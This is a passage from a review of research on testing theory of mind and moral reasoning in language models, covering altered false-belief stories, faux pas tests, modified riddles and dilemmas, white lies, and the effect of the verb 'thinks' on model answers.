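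Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hurt weaker models more. They gave 13 openly available models the same problems in a more demanding and a less demanding format. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the more demanding format, the model had to write out the price of the coat. In the less demanding format, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answer, $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer, $3. They made a similar comparison for digit puzzles. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question about language with reading its probabilities directly.

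Models generally scored lower on the more demanding formats, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant in three of the four areas, but not in reasoning problems like the one about the coat. The gap also shrank in the one model tracked during training, in both areas checked. A researcher using only the demanding format could therefore wrongly conclude that a small model lacks an ability.

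None of these tasks involved theory of mind, so applying the result to altered stories is an analogy. Pi and colleagues say their results support the argument that altered stories can add demands that hide an ability, but those results fit Hu and Frank's pattern imperfectly. Stating the recognition multiplied GPT-4's odds of a right answer by about 34, from roughly 1:4 to nearly 9:1, but multiplied GPT-3.5's odds by only about 4. If the sentence merely removed an obstacle, the weaker model should have benefited more. Pi and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was missing other steps too, but two models are too few to tell.

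It is also unclear which abilities count as auxiliary. Knowing how clear plastic works is easy to call auxiliary, but knowing that people recognize what they look at is harder to classify that way. Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal. This matters for the transparent container, because the verdict on the model depends on whether the missing step is a task demand or part of the ability being tested.

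Hu and colleagues extend the argument to theory-of-mind tests in their 2025 review. Ullman is one of the three authors, so the review partly qualifies his own earlier experiment. The three still think altered stories are the right approach, but they warn that models can fail them for reasons other than an inability to track mental states. As models improve, researchers have to write more complicated stories to make them fail, and those stories increasingly test physical reasoning, vocabulary or memory for characters.

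Turning a scene into text adds another complication, because a reader assumes that the writer had a reason for mentioning each detail, while a child watching puppets can decide what to pay attention to. Hu and colleagues give an example from Shapira and colleagues' test, in which a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label is "video files". The boss tells a new engineer to ignore the label before she reads it. The expected answer is that the engineer believes her boss, but the word "confusingly" might reasonably lead a reader to expect her to be confused. Pi and colleagues took their stories from the same test and did not vary this sort of framing, so their results can't show how much it contributes.

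Models can also give the right answer for the wrong reason without relying on position or wording in the story. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Asked where Anne will look for it, a model might answer "kitchen" because forks are usually kept there. Success on a test therefore doesn't guarantee that the model tracked Anne's belief, even if every obstacle has been removed from the test.

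Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching their computation, which helps explain why studies of models seem to conflict. Most of the favourable evidence concerns answers, while most altered stories are meant to test the computation. GPT-4 could match people's answers on ordinary stories and still use a different computation. Even a model that used the same computation as people would not necessarily have a theory of mind in the strictest sense, which requires inferring beliefs and desires from the actions they would explain.

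The purpose of the test also affects how much the cause of a failure matters. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer whose product could harm someone may want a model to handle any story, however complicated. For that developer, a failure caused by transparent plastic still counts. A scientist who wants to know whether the model represents beliefs needs a test that isolates that ability.

### Children who pass the hard question and fail the easy one

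A similar dispute concerns children who pass false-belief tasks but fail true-belief ones. One explanation is that they never understood beliefs, and the other is that something about the true-belief task makes them fail.

Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues (2010), in *True or False*, took the first view and attributed the errors to perceptual access reasoning, the rule that people who see are right and people who don't are wrong. One of their true-belief stories distinguishes using this rule from understanding belief. A girl puts an object in a box and leaves. Her sister takes it out, considers another box, and puts it back in the first. The girl didn't see any of this, so someone using the rule would expect her to look in the wrong box, even though her belief is still true.

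Their three studies, with 188 children, found the pattern they expected. Three-year-olds did well because they answered with the real location, four- and five-year-olds did badly, and most children reasoned about beliefs only after age six. False-belief tasks with three locations provide further support, since four- and five-year-olds often choose the place where the object has never been, as the article *Perceptual access reasoning* notes.

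Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, attributed the difficulty to the question. Adults rarely ask what someone believes unless there is some chance that the person is mistaken. If three people are looking at a cat and one asks another about the third, "What does she believe this is?", the natural reaction is to wonder whether it is really a cat. A three-year-old takes such a question literally, but an older child may decide that the obvious answer can't be what the adult wants.

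To test this, Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy used a true-belief story in which the character comes back before the object moves and watches the move. The rule about seeing gives the right answer here, but four-, five- and six-year-olds scored below chance, while ten-year-olds did well and adults made no mistakes. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy then gave other children a story with two characters, one of whom had missed the move, so that there was a reason to ask the question. On the standard version of this story, four-year-olds answered about 70% of the true-belief questions correctly and six-year-olds about 84%, even though the informed character had left and returned after the move, a case where the rule should give the wrong answer.

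That is strong evidence against the rule as a complete explanation, but the pragmatic account also has unresolved problems. The 2010 studies had already tested several pragmatic explanations and rejected them. In *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) tried various ways of making the question less strange, with mixed results. Warning children that some "baby questions" were coming helped under some conditions. Having an ignorant person ask did not help, nor did a story in which the character's belief changed over time.

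They also removed the question. A helper saw which of two boxes held a sticker and later pointed to one of them, and the child had to find the sticker. Every age group did well when the helper had watched the boxes change places. But four-year-olds did worse than chance when the helper had missed the swap, which suggests that they searched wherever the helper pointed. Their success in the true-belief version is therefore little evidence that they understand belief.

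A 2025 experiment by Schidelko and Rakoczy produced a result similar to the SCALPEL findings. Children also did well on the plain true-belief story when the experimenter stressed that the character had seen the object move. Schidelko and Rakoczy made two other changes at the same time, so the reminder may not fully explain the result. Still, telling a child that the character saw the move gives away part of the answer, just as telling GPT-4 that Anna recognized the ice cream did.

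In October 2026, Rakoczy and Schidelko suggested a compromise, in which children can represent beliefs but sometimes use a simpler rule instead. The same could be true of a language model, which might use what a character knows in one story and a familiar plot in another, depending on the wording. A test designed only to show whether the model has theory of mind would miss this variation.

### What human mistakes imply for models

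Adults make mistakes on altered stories too. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave Ullman-style alterations to 757 people, who failed half of them. Only 5 of 51 people made an error on the ordinary false-belief stories. The alterations are therefore harder for adults than had been assumed. Hu and colleagues note that people still did significantly better than the models.

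Adults are the best available example of a system that tracks beliefs, so their error rates help measure how strongly a model's failure counts as evidence. If 40% of adults gave the old answer to an altered story, one such failure by a model would multiply the odds in favour of a surface rule by only 1/0.4, or 2.5.

This doesn't account for a model that fails much more often than people do. Suppose adults give the old answer 40% of the time and a model gives it in eight out of ten separate stories. A true error rate of 80% would fit the model's result about 28 times better than a rate of 40%. The gap would then need explaining, although the cause could still be an extra demand that is hard for models but easy for people.

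A person's wrong answer also doesn't show that they were tracking beliefs and made a mistake. Strachan and colleagues point out that people, like models, may have stuck to the familiar script or overlooked the transparency. People may also have read carelessly or been misled by ambiguous wording. Pi and colleagues suggest testing people with their method to find out. If telling people that Anna looks at the container were enough to correct their answers, the comparison with GPT-4 would be much more informative, because GPT-4 still chose wrongly most of the time after being told the same thing.

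## A default answer that happens to be right: faux pas stories and altered dilemmas

A model can also get full marks while ignoring the story, if every item on the test has the same right answer and the model always gives it. It may even beat people, who sometimes hesitate or read more into a question than its designers intended. Something close to this happened on the faux pas test, which psychologists developed for children aged about seven to eleven. In this test, a faux pas is a remark that hurts the listener because the speaker doesn't know, or has forgotten, a relevant fact.

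### The test on which Llama 2 beat people

In one story, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. Four questions follow: whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, a detail of the story's events, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. In every story, the correct answer to the first question is "yes", and the correct answer to the last, about the speaker's knowledge, is "no".

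In 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave 51 people ten published faux pas stories and five new ones. They also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, on the same stories, 15 times each. They scored only the question about what the speaker knew, because several people had seemed unwilling to say that a forgetful speaker had done anything wrong.

Llama 2 scored 100% in all but one of its runs, significantly better than people. GPT-4 scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right except on one story. This was odd because GPT-4 did better than people, and Llama 2 did worse, on irony, hints, and stories about lies and misunderstandings.

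Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation, since Llama 2 did about as well on the new stories as on the published ones. But the new stories also had "no" as their right answer, so they could not expose a model that simply preferred it. Suppose a model answers "didn't know" with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the story, and a share *p* of the stories contain a faux pas. In the other stories, the speaker did know. The model's expected score is then

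*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

On the standard test, *p* is 1, so the score equals *q*, how often the model attributes ignorance. If attributing ignorance were wrong in half the stories, the score would be 50% for every value of *q*.

### Why GPT-4 would not commit itself

Only two of the GPT models' 349 responses said that the speaker knew. Most of the wrong answers said that the story did not give enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might fail to infer the speaker's state of mind, or it might generate several possibilities without ranking them. It might also rank ignorance as the most likely explanation but not commit to it in its answer.

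To separate these explanations, they asked whether the speaker *more likely* knew or didn't know. A model that could not infer the speaker's state of mind should still fail, and one that could not rank the possibilities should present both as equally plausible. GPT-4 answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved but missed the faux pas on about 9% of items.

This result has the same weakness as Llama 2's high score, because "more likely that she didn't know" is the right answer for every faux pas story. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael was awkward at school and spent his time alone writing poetry, but has since become confident. At a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. In the faux pas version, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't there, evidently not recognizing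 Michael. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the third version, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she recognizes him. Only her remark differs between versions, so a model that always prefers the same answer would give it for all three.

At least 50 people answered each version, 900 in all, and each model answered each version 15 times in separate sessions. People and both GPT models answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral remark, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. Llama 2 also distinguished the faux pas from the neutral remark, but its answers to the neutral and knowledge-implied versions did not differ significantly. Strachan and colleagues concluded that Llama 2's high score was probably illusory and due to a bias towards attributing ignorance.

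The statistics support that conclusion only weakly. The Bayes factor for a difference between the two versions was 0.56, so the data were less than twice as likely if Llama 2 treated the versions alike than if it treated them differently. The faux pas also changed Llama 2's answers, so it was not ignoring the story. It may have leaned towards "didn't know" too strongly for hints of knowledge to overcome.

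Its answers to the opening question are less open to doubt. The table shows how often the answer was that someone had said something they shouldn't have.

| Respondent | Faux pas | Neutral remark | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 2 answered that someone had said something wrong even in a story where Amanda only wanted to know where the bar was. If every story in the test had contained a faux pas, it would have scored 16 points higher than people on this question.

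GPT-4's caution is harder to judge. It answered that it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral versions, while people did so in 28 of 303. GPT-4's answer seems better here, since a question about the bar doesn't show what Amanda remembers. The original story is ambiguous too, because Lisa could have known that the curtains were new and been rude. The normative answer relies on the assumption that a best friend wouldn't be. But GPT-4 was also unsure in 17 of 90 responses when the remark implied that the speaker knew, which does look too cautious, since none of the 298 people were unsure. Strachan and colleagues suggest that the caution came from training meant to stop the model from making unsupported claims, but they did not test this.

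### Adding stories without a faux pas

The published test includes control stories in which nobody says anything wrong. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023) gave 14 models ten faux pas stories and ten controls. The table covers the six models that passed at least one story. The "any offence" columns show how many times the model answered the opening question correctly, and the "all four" columns show how many stories it got right on every question.

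| Model | Faux pas: any offence | Controls: any offence | Faux pas: all four | Controls: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 5 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| T5-11b | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Flan-T5-large, a fairly small model from Google, was the best at detecting a faux pas but got every control story wrong. Assuming each wrong answer was the opposite of the right one, it answered "yes" to 19 of the 20 stories. ChatGPT and GPT-3 tended to answer "no", missing about half of the faux pas but never reporting one in a control. When a story counts as correct only if all four questions about it are answered correctly, children aged nine to eleven average 8.2 out of ten on the faux pas stories, roughly twice the best model's score.

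The zeros in the last column have a different cause. The question "What did they say that they should not have said?" presupposes that someone misspoke. GPT-3 had correctly answered that nobody misspoke in all ten control stories, yet it got this follow-up wrong every time. The models that failed it picked out a harmless remark or invented one. Only ChatGPT handled the question, partly because it could see its earlier answers in the chat window, as Shapira and colleagues found when they later tested it without that history.

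They had also told the models to give the most probable answer if in doubt. With that instruction, ChatGPT was right about the speaker's knowledge in seven of the ten faux pas stories. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored close to zero when Strachan and colleagues asked the question without that instruction. The two studies used different versions and formats, but the contrast fits the idea that these models could often infer the speaker's ignorance and yet often didn't state it without being told to give a best guess. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that twenty stories are too few to rank the models.

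### Dilemmas with one fact changed

Some default answers are specific to one famous story rather than a whole type of test. In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In a study published in *NPJ Digital Medicine* in July 2025, Shelly Soffer of Rabin Medical Center in Israel and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some of the commercial models they tested still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

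The researchers also altered a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version the parents have already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the refusal. Mount Sinai's announcement gives no figures for these errors, only "some" and "many", so it shows that they happen but not how often.

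The transfusion case avoids several problems with Ullman's transparent containers. The model needs no knowledge of physics and doesn't have to work out what anyone can see, because the text states that the parents agreed. Recommending that doctors override the parents is the accepted answer to the original case, but it makes no sense in this one. The surgeon riddle is less clear-cut, because someone who hears a famous riddle told wrongly may answer the version they think the speaker meant, and a model may do something similar.

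*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, grants that models keep answering "mother" even when the riddle stresses that the surgeon is a man. But it compares this mistake to the Moses illusion. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. If people also match a question too quickly to a learned answer, an isolated failure like this is poor evidence that a model cannot reason.

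In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured how often people and models make such mistakes. They took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. For example, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each riddle ten times without extended reasoning. A hundred people answered six riddles each.

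| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Trick answers to originals | Trick answers to altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

Models averaged 68% over both kinds of riddle and people 66%, but models did worse on the altered riddles and people did worse on the originals. People also have a default. They tend to take questions literally, which is right on the altered riddles, so part of their 80.5% there comes from the same kind of luck as Llama 2's score on faux pas. It is fairer to compare how much each group changed its approach when the trick was removed. The share of trick answers fell by 52 points for people and 33 for models, so people adapted more, but the gap is smaller than the accuracy scores suggest.

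Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered one. A remembered answer would explain these opposite effects, but ordinary difficulty would not. Most of the riddles are not social, however, and a few of the altered ones, such as what to call a fly with wings, have no single obvious answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right overall and usually dropped the trick when it was no longer needed, so not all models have this habit.

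Extended reasoning does not always help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. An ordinary model answered correctly, but a reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and did the standard Fibonacci calculation.

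### White lies and the reasons for them

In the faux pas test, models could recognize an offence and still get the speaker's state of mind wrong. Similarly, a respondent can notice that a white lie is false without understanding that the speaker told it to spare someone's feelings. In *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 conversations containing such lies and asked, among other things, whether the statement was true and why the speaker made it.

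They also varied how easily a reader could detect the lie. Suppose someone declines an invitation by claiming to have a reservation that evening. Other parts of the conversation may reveal that there is no reservation, only that the speaker has no definite plans, or only that they want to decline without causing hurt. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that two leading models of the time answered correctly.

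| What the conversation reveals | GPT-4o: statement is false | GPT-4o: motive | DeepSeek-V3: statement is false | DeepSeek-V3: motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | 79% | 56% | 79% | 88% |
| Something that casts doubt on it | 70% | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| Only the motive | 61% | 43% | 35% | 65% |

When the conversation contradicted the lie, GPT-4o spotted the lie much more often than it chose the right motive. When only the motive was available, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right motive in 65% of conversations but identified the lie as false in only 35%, so in at least 30% it explained a lie that it had not identified as false. It apparently accepted statements as true unless something contradicted them. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 34, 27 and 23 conversations, so small differences between them mean little.

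The best model answered both questions correctly less than half the time. People scored above 85% on every type of question, although only 12 took part. Extended reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than its ordinary one, but OpenAI's did worse than GPT-4o.

The models did especially well on lies such as telling a child that Santa is real. A model can recognize that statement as false from general knowledge, without tracking who in the conversation knows what. The models also did better when they were given answer options. When they had to explain the motive in their own words, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 75% to between 26% and 36%, depending on the scoring method, and GPT-4o fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%. Some of that drop may be due to the scoring, which matched each explanation to the nearest original option and could have mismatched a good answer that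 was worded unusually. But a model that chooses "to avoid hurting her feelings" from a list may be choosing it because that is the usual reason for a white lie.

### Moral output and moral competence

Haas and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, drew a similar distinction for moral advice in a 2026 *Nature* paper, separating moral performance from moral competence. Co-author Joshua May told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them based on morally relevant considerations. A model that always recommends overriding parents who refuse a transfusion may perform well on the standard case, but its answer to the altered case is evidence that the refusal did not determine its recommendation.

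Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it the facsimile problem. Models have read the well-known dilemmas along with decades of commentary, so a sensible answer may reproduce that commentary, even when it comes with a sensible explanation. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that nothing in the models' architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning given in the answer.

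Haas and colleagues' remedy is to write dilemmas that models have not seen and then vary the details. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, so adding the party should change a model's answer. Moving the lie from a Monday to a Tuesday should not. This is the same logic as belief-changing and belief-preserving edits, with moral reasons in place of beliefs. Haas and colleagues also want researchers to vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same moral question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. May thinks that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it.

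Strachan and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might be able to infer what a speaker knew and still perform badly because it would not commit to an answer. A test can therefore hide an ability as well as create the appearance of one. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that tests have hidden models' ability in moral reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar examine MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the criteria a good analysis should meet. Models' open-ended analyses meet roughly 60–75% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the list of criteria themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84–89% of the philosophers' criteria. Lists from four much smaller models covered 81–86%, although their open-ended analyses had met only 53–58%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44%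 of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about generality. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes low benchmark scores as proof that models overlook moral considerations. Like Hu and Frank's results, it suggests that a demanding format can hide what smaller models know. It is a much weaker reply to Haas and colleagues, and Zhu and Lazar themselves leave the relation between performance and competence open. A model could learn from commentary to list the considerations that usually apply to a dilemma. The coverage measure also credits each matching point without penalising irrelevant ones, which favours a model that lists everything. This worry is more serious because a model with only three billion parameters covered 81% of the points, nearly as many as the frontier models. Asking for the list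 twice, once with the parents refusing the transfusion and once with them consenting, would test more directly whether the model's considerations depend on the facts of the case.

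## The word "thinks" as a cue to the answer

Llama 2 gave its default answer to nearly every faux pas story, but in other models a single verb can trigger the default. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and then watches Marta move it to the fridge. He goes out for snacks, comes home and wants to serve the wine. The last sentence is either "David goes to get the wine from the" or "David thinks the wine is in the". The missing word should be "fridge" in both, because David saw her move it. But many models favor "garage" much more when the sentence contains "thinks".

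### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote twelve stories of this kind, each in 16 versions. The versions combine four two-way choices: whether David watches the move or is out when it happens, whether the last sentence uses "thinks" or an action phrase such as "goes to get", which place the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. Every version mentions each place twice. A model that always picked the first place mentioned, or always the last, would get half of the 192 passages right. In the true-belief versions, David leaves after the move and comes back, so perceptual access reasoning fails on them too.

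The verb doesn't affect what David believes, so it shouldn't change the answer. Suppose a model relies on the verb alone, naming the original place after "thinks" and the object's real location after "goes to get". It would be right in every false-belief story with "thinks" and every true-belief story with "goes to get", and wrong in all the others. Its average would be 50%, so only separate scores for the four combinations of verb and belief would reveal the rule.

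Trott and colleagues also gave the stories to 1,156 people online, who each read one story and filled in the missing word. Of the 613 people whose answers they kept, 82.7% were right, counting false-belief and true-belief stories together. They excluded most of the others for failing to say correctly where the object was at the start and at the end. Among everyone who named one of the two places, 73.1% were right, slightly below the 74.5% accuracy of the January 2022 version of GPT-3. Many of the excluded people probably weren't paying attention, since three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place. The 82.7% figure is therefore the better guide to how attentive adults answer, although the check also removed anyone who paid attention but misunderstood the story.

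GPT-3's answers depended on both what the character had seen and the verb. Trott and colleagues' estimate implies that "thinks" multiplied the odds of the original place over the real one by about 19. Mentioning the original place first multiplied them by about four. Memorized stories are an unlikely cause, since Jones, Trott and Bergen looked for signs that the stories were in GPT-3's training data and found none (*Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*).

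### The same stories on open models

OpenAI has since retired that version of GPT-3, and a result from one model is weak evidence. In March 2026, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn ran the 192 passages on 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*). The models came from six families and had between 270 million and 70 billion parameters. For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two places and counted the more probable one as its answer.

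The word "thinks" made models more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when the character had watched it. The table gives results for OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, at the end of pretraining (the first stage of training). Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| | Missed the move, "thinks" | Missed the move, action phrase | Watched the move, "thinks" | Watched the move, action phrase |
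|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb rule alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 29.2% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.2% | 4.2% | 68.8% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 93.8% | 54.2% | 18.8% | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 97.9% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 75.0% |

Testing the 13B model only on false-belief stories with "thinks" would have made it look nearly perfect, but it got only 9 of 48 true-belief passages right with the same verb. That difference is large enough to matter, although small differences mean little because each percentage covers 48 passages but only twelve different stories.

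Across all 17 models, larger ones did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. The drop on true-belief stories is not much of a loss, because a small model can get them right without tracking what the character believes. The smallest OLMo 2 model named the object's real location in about three-quarters of the passages, whether or not the character had seen the move. That answer is right when the character's belief is true and wrong when it is false.

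It is fairer to compare how far each feature of the passage shifts the answer. In the 13B model, having the character miss the move raised the share of original-place answers by 28 percentage points on average, while "thinks" raised it by 55. The 32B model, where the figures were 46 and 27, was the only one of the four whose answers depended more on what the character saw than on the verb. It also had the highest average over all the passages, at 73%.

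The action phrase isn't quite neutral, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues treat it as the version that leaves the belief implicit. "David goes to get the wine from the garage" can suggest that David succeeds, which would mean the wine is in the garage. The 7B model named the real location in 94 of the 96 passages that ended with the action phrase, including nearly all of those in which the character had missed the move. The gap between the two endings may therefore come partly from "goes to get" pulling the answer towards the real location, as well as from "thinks" pushing it away. A third, more neutral ending would help to separate these effects.

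Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models from five families on the passages. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character had seen. The average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 four years earlier. Most models favoured the original place after "thinks", and this effect was stronger in larger models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had found it about equally strong at every size, so whether it grows with size is unsettled. Trott and colleagues also tested seven models outside the main sample, with up to 72 billion parameters, and all of them showed the verb effect.

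Neither study tested the leading commercial models, partly because developers say little about how they train them. It is not known whether the strongest models of late 2026 still have this bias.

### When the pattern appears in training

The developers of OLMo 2 also published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used these to see when the 7B model acquired different abilities. It passed 80% on a test of English grammar within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to do better than chance on the false-belief passages with any consistency. Its grammar scores then stayed steady, while its scores on the false-belief passages kept fluctuating.

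The pattern with "thinks" appeared even later in the 13B model. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tracked this model through the main stage of its pretraining, on 5 trillion tokens. Towards the end of that stage, the model's accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" fell suddenly from above chance to below it. Around the same time, its accuracy on false-belief stories with the action phrase rose above chance.

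The model became more likely to name the original place in both cases, even though one change looks like a decline and the other like an improvement. This suggests that the model shifted towards the false-belief answer in general, and that the word "thinks" added to the shift. The model still named the real location in most true-belief stories with the action phrase, so it was not giving the false-belief answer regardless of the story.

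Model size alone did not produce these results. Rivière and colleagues also tested Pythia, an older family of models trained on about 300 billion tokens each, and these stayed around chance overall, even with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model also made little progress, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed the pattern without removing it. In the larger sample, versions trained to follow instructions recovered some of the lost accuracy on false-belief stories with the action phrase. Reasoning versions did better than the original models overall, but worse on those stories and on true-belief stories.

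Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that reasoning training specialises models for false-belief questions that contain "thinks". The evidence for this is thin, because only two of the six model families had reasoning versions. The researchers also scored the word that would come straight after the story, so these models could not write out any steps. De Haan and colleagues, who let models reason before answering, found that reasoning helped with altered stories.

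In OLMo 2 itself, supervised fine-tuning on example answers helped the smaller models with false beliefs, as did training on pairs of answers with one marked as better. True-belief scores mostly stayed the same, but the 32B model's dropped markedly. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this model was large enough to have learned the general plot of false-belief tests and was matching stories to it.

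### What Marta thinks

Ullman's most informative change was to ask about the person who had moved the cat. Rivière and colleagues did the same with all 192 passages, so the last sentence became, for example, "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine to the fridge herself, so the answer is "fridge" in every version.

When the sentence contained "thinks", the 13B model at the end of the main pretraining stage favoured the garage. It also gave the garage more probability when David had missed the move than when he had watched it, although his absence does not change what Marta knows. The model in effect attributed some of David's false belief to her. The verb had the larger influence. Rivière and colleagues estimate that "thinks" multiplied the odds of the garage by about nine, and David's absence by about two and a half.

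The model could still answer basic factual questions about the wine. In further passages, Rivière and colleagues asked where the object was at the start and at the end, who had put it in its original place and who had moved it. The model learned to answer the two location questions earlier in training than the belief questions, and got more of them right. It also usually identified correctly who had moved the object.

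However, the model tended to name the mover again when asked who had put the object in its original place. Rivière and colleagues find it striking that the model can identify Marta as the mover and still get her belief wrong. But a model that tends to answer "Marta" to any question about who did something would identify the mover correctly without working it out. The answers about location are better evidence that the model followed the story, and they make it harder to attribute its error about Marta's belief to losing track of the wine.

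### Adding and subtracting the effect of "thinks"

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked for the effect of "thinks" in these activations. They chose the instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 7B because its answers differed so much between the two endings.

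They took pairs of passages that were identical up to the last sentence and recorded the activations at the final token of each. They then subtracted the activations for the action phrase from those for "thinks" and called the result a think vector. This is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's activations to see how its answers change. For each story, they built the vector from the other eleven, so it could not carry information about that story's places. They tried layers 8 to 16 and found the strongest effects in layers 10 to 12.

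| Passage | Accuracy after adding the vector | Accuracy after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, action phrase | Rose | Fell |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | Fell | Fell |
| Watched the move, action phrase | Fell | Rose |
| Watched the move, "thinks" | Changed little | Rose |

If the vector pushes answers towards the original place, adding it should help on false-belief stories and hurt on true-belief ones, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Six of the eight results fit this prediction. The other two came from adding the vector to passages that already contained "thinks". The model was already close to its maximum on the false-belief versions of these passages, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the redundant push disrupted it.

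The most informative result is that subtracting the vector improved accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks". The text still included the information that David had watched the move, and weakening the effect of the last sentence led the model to the right answer more often. But subtracting the vector may simply make the model name the object's real location, which is always the right answer in true-belief stories. That would also explain why accuracy fell on false-belief stories.

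Kouwenhoven and colleagues call the vector the causal driver of the behaviour, which seems too strong. The experiment shows that moving the activations in this direction can change the answer, but it doesn't rule out other causes when no one intervenes. The vector also contains every consistent difference between the two endings. One ending states a location and the other describes an errand, so some of the effect attributed to "thinks" by the label "think vector" may come from "goes to get". They mention that asking factual questions during steering would be a useful check. Probes and causal tracing could test whether the model also keeps a separate record of David's belief.

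### What people hear in "thinks"

The bias towards the original place may come from the ordinary meaning of "thinks". If I know that Bo went to the store and that Alex is aware of it, I will normally say that Alex *knows* Bo went. Saying that Alex *thinks* so suggests that I am unsure or that Alex is wrong. Linguists call this suggestion an anti-presupposition. Training text contains many sentences where "thinks" describes a mistaken belief, so a model probably learns to associate the two.

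In their 2026 study, Trott and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the 613 people and found that they too named the original place more often after "thinks", with an estimated odds about 2.8 times as high as after the action phrase. This put people almost exactly in the middle of the 41 models. So a model that leans towards "garage" after "thinks" is, to that extent, responding to the sentence as people do.
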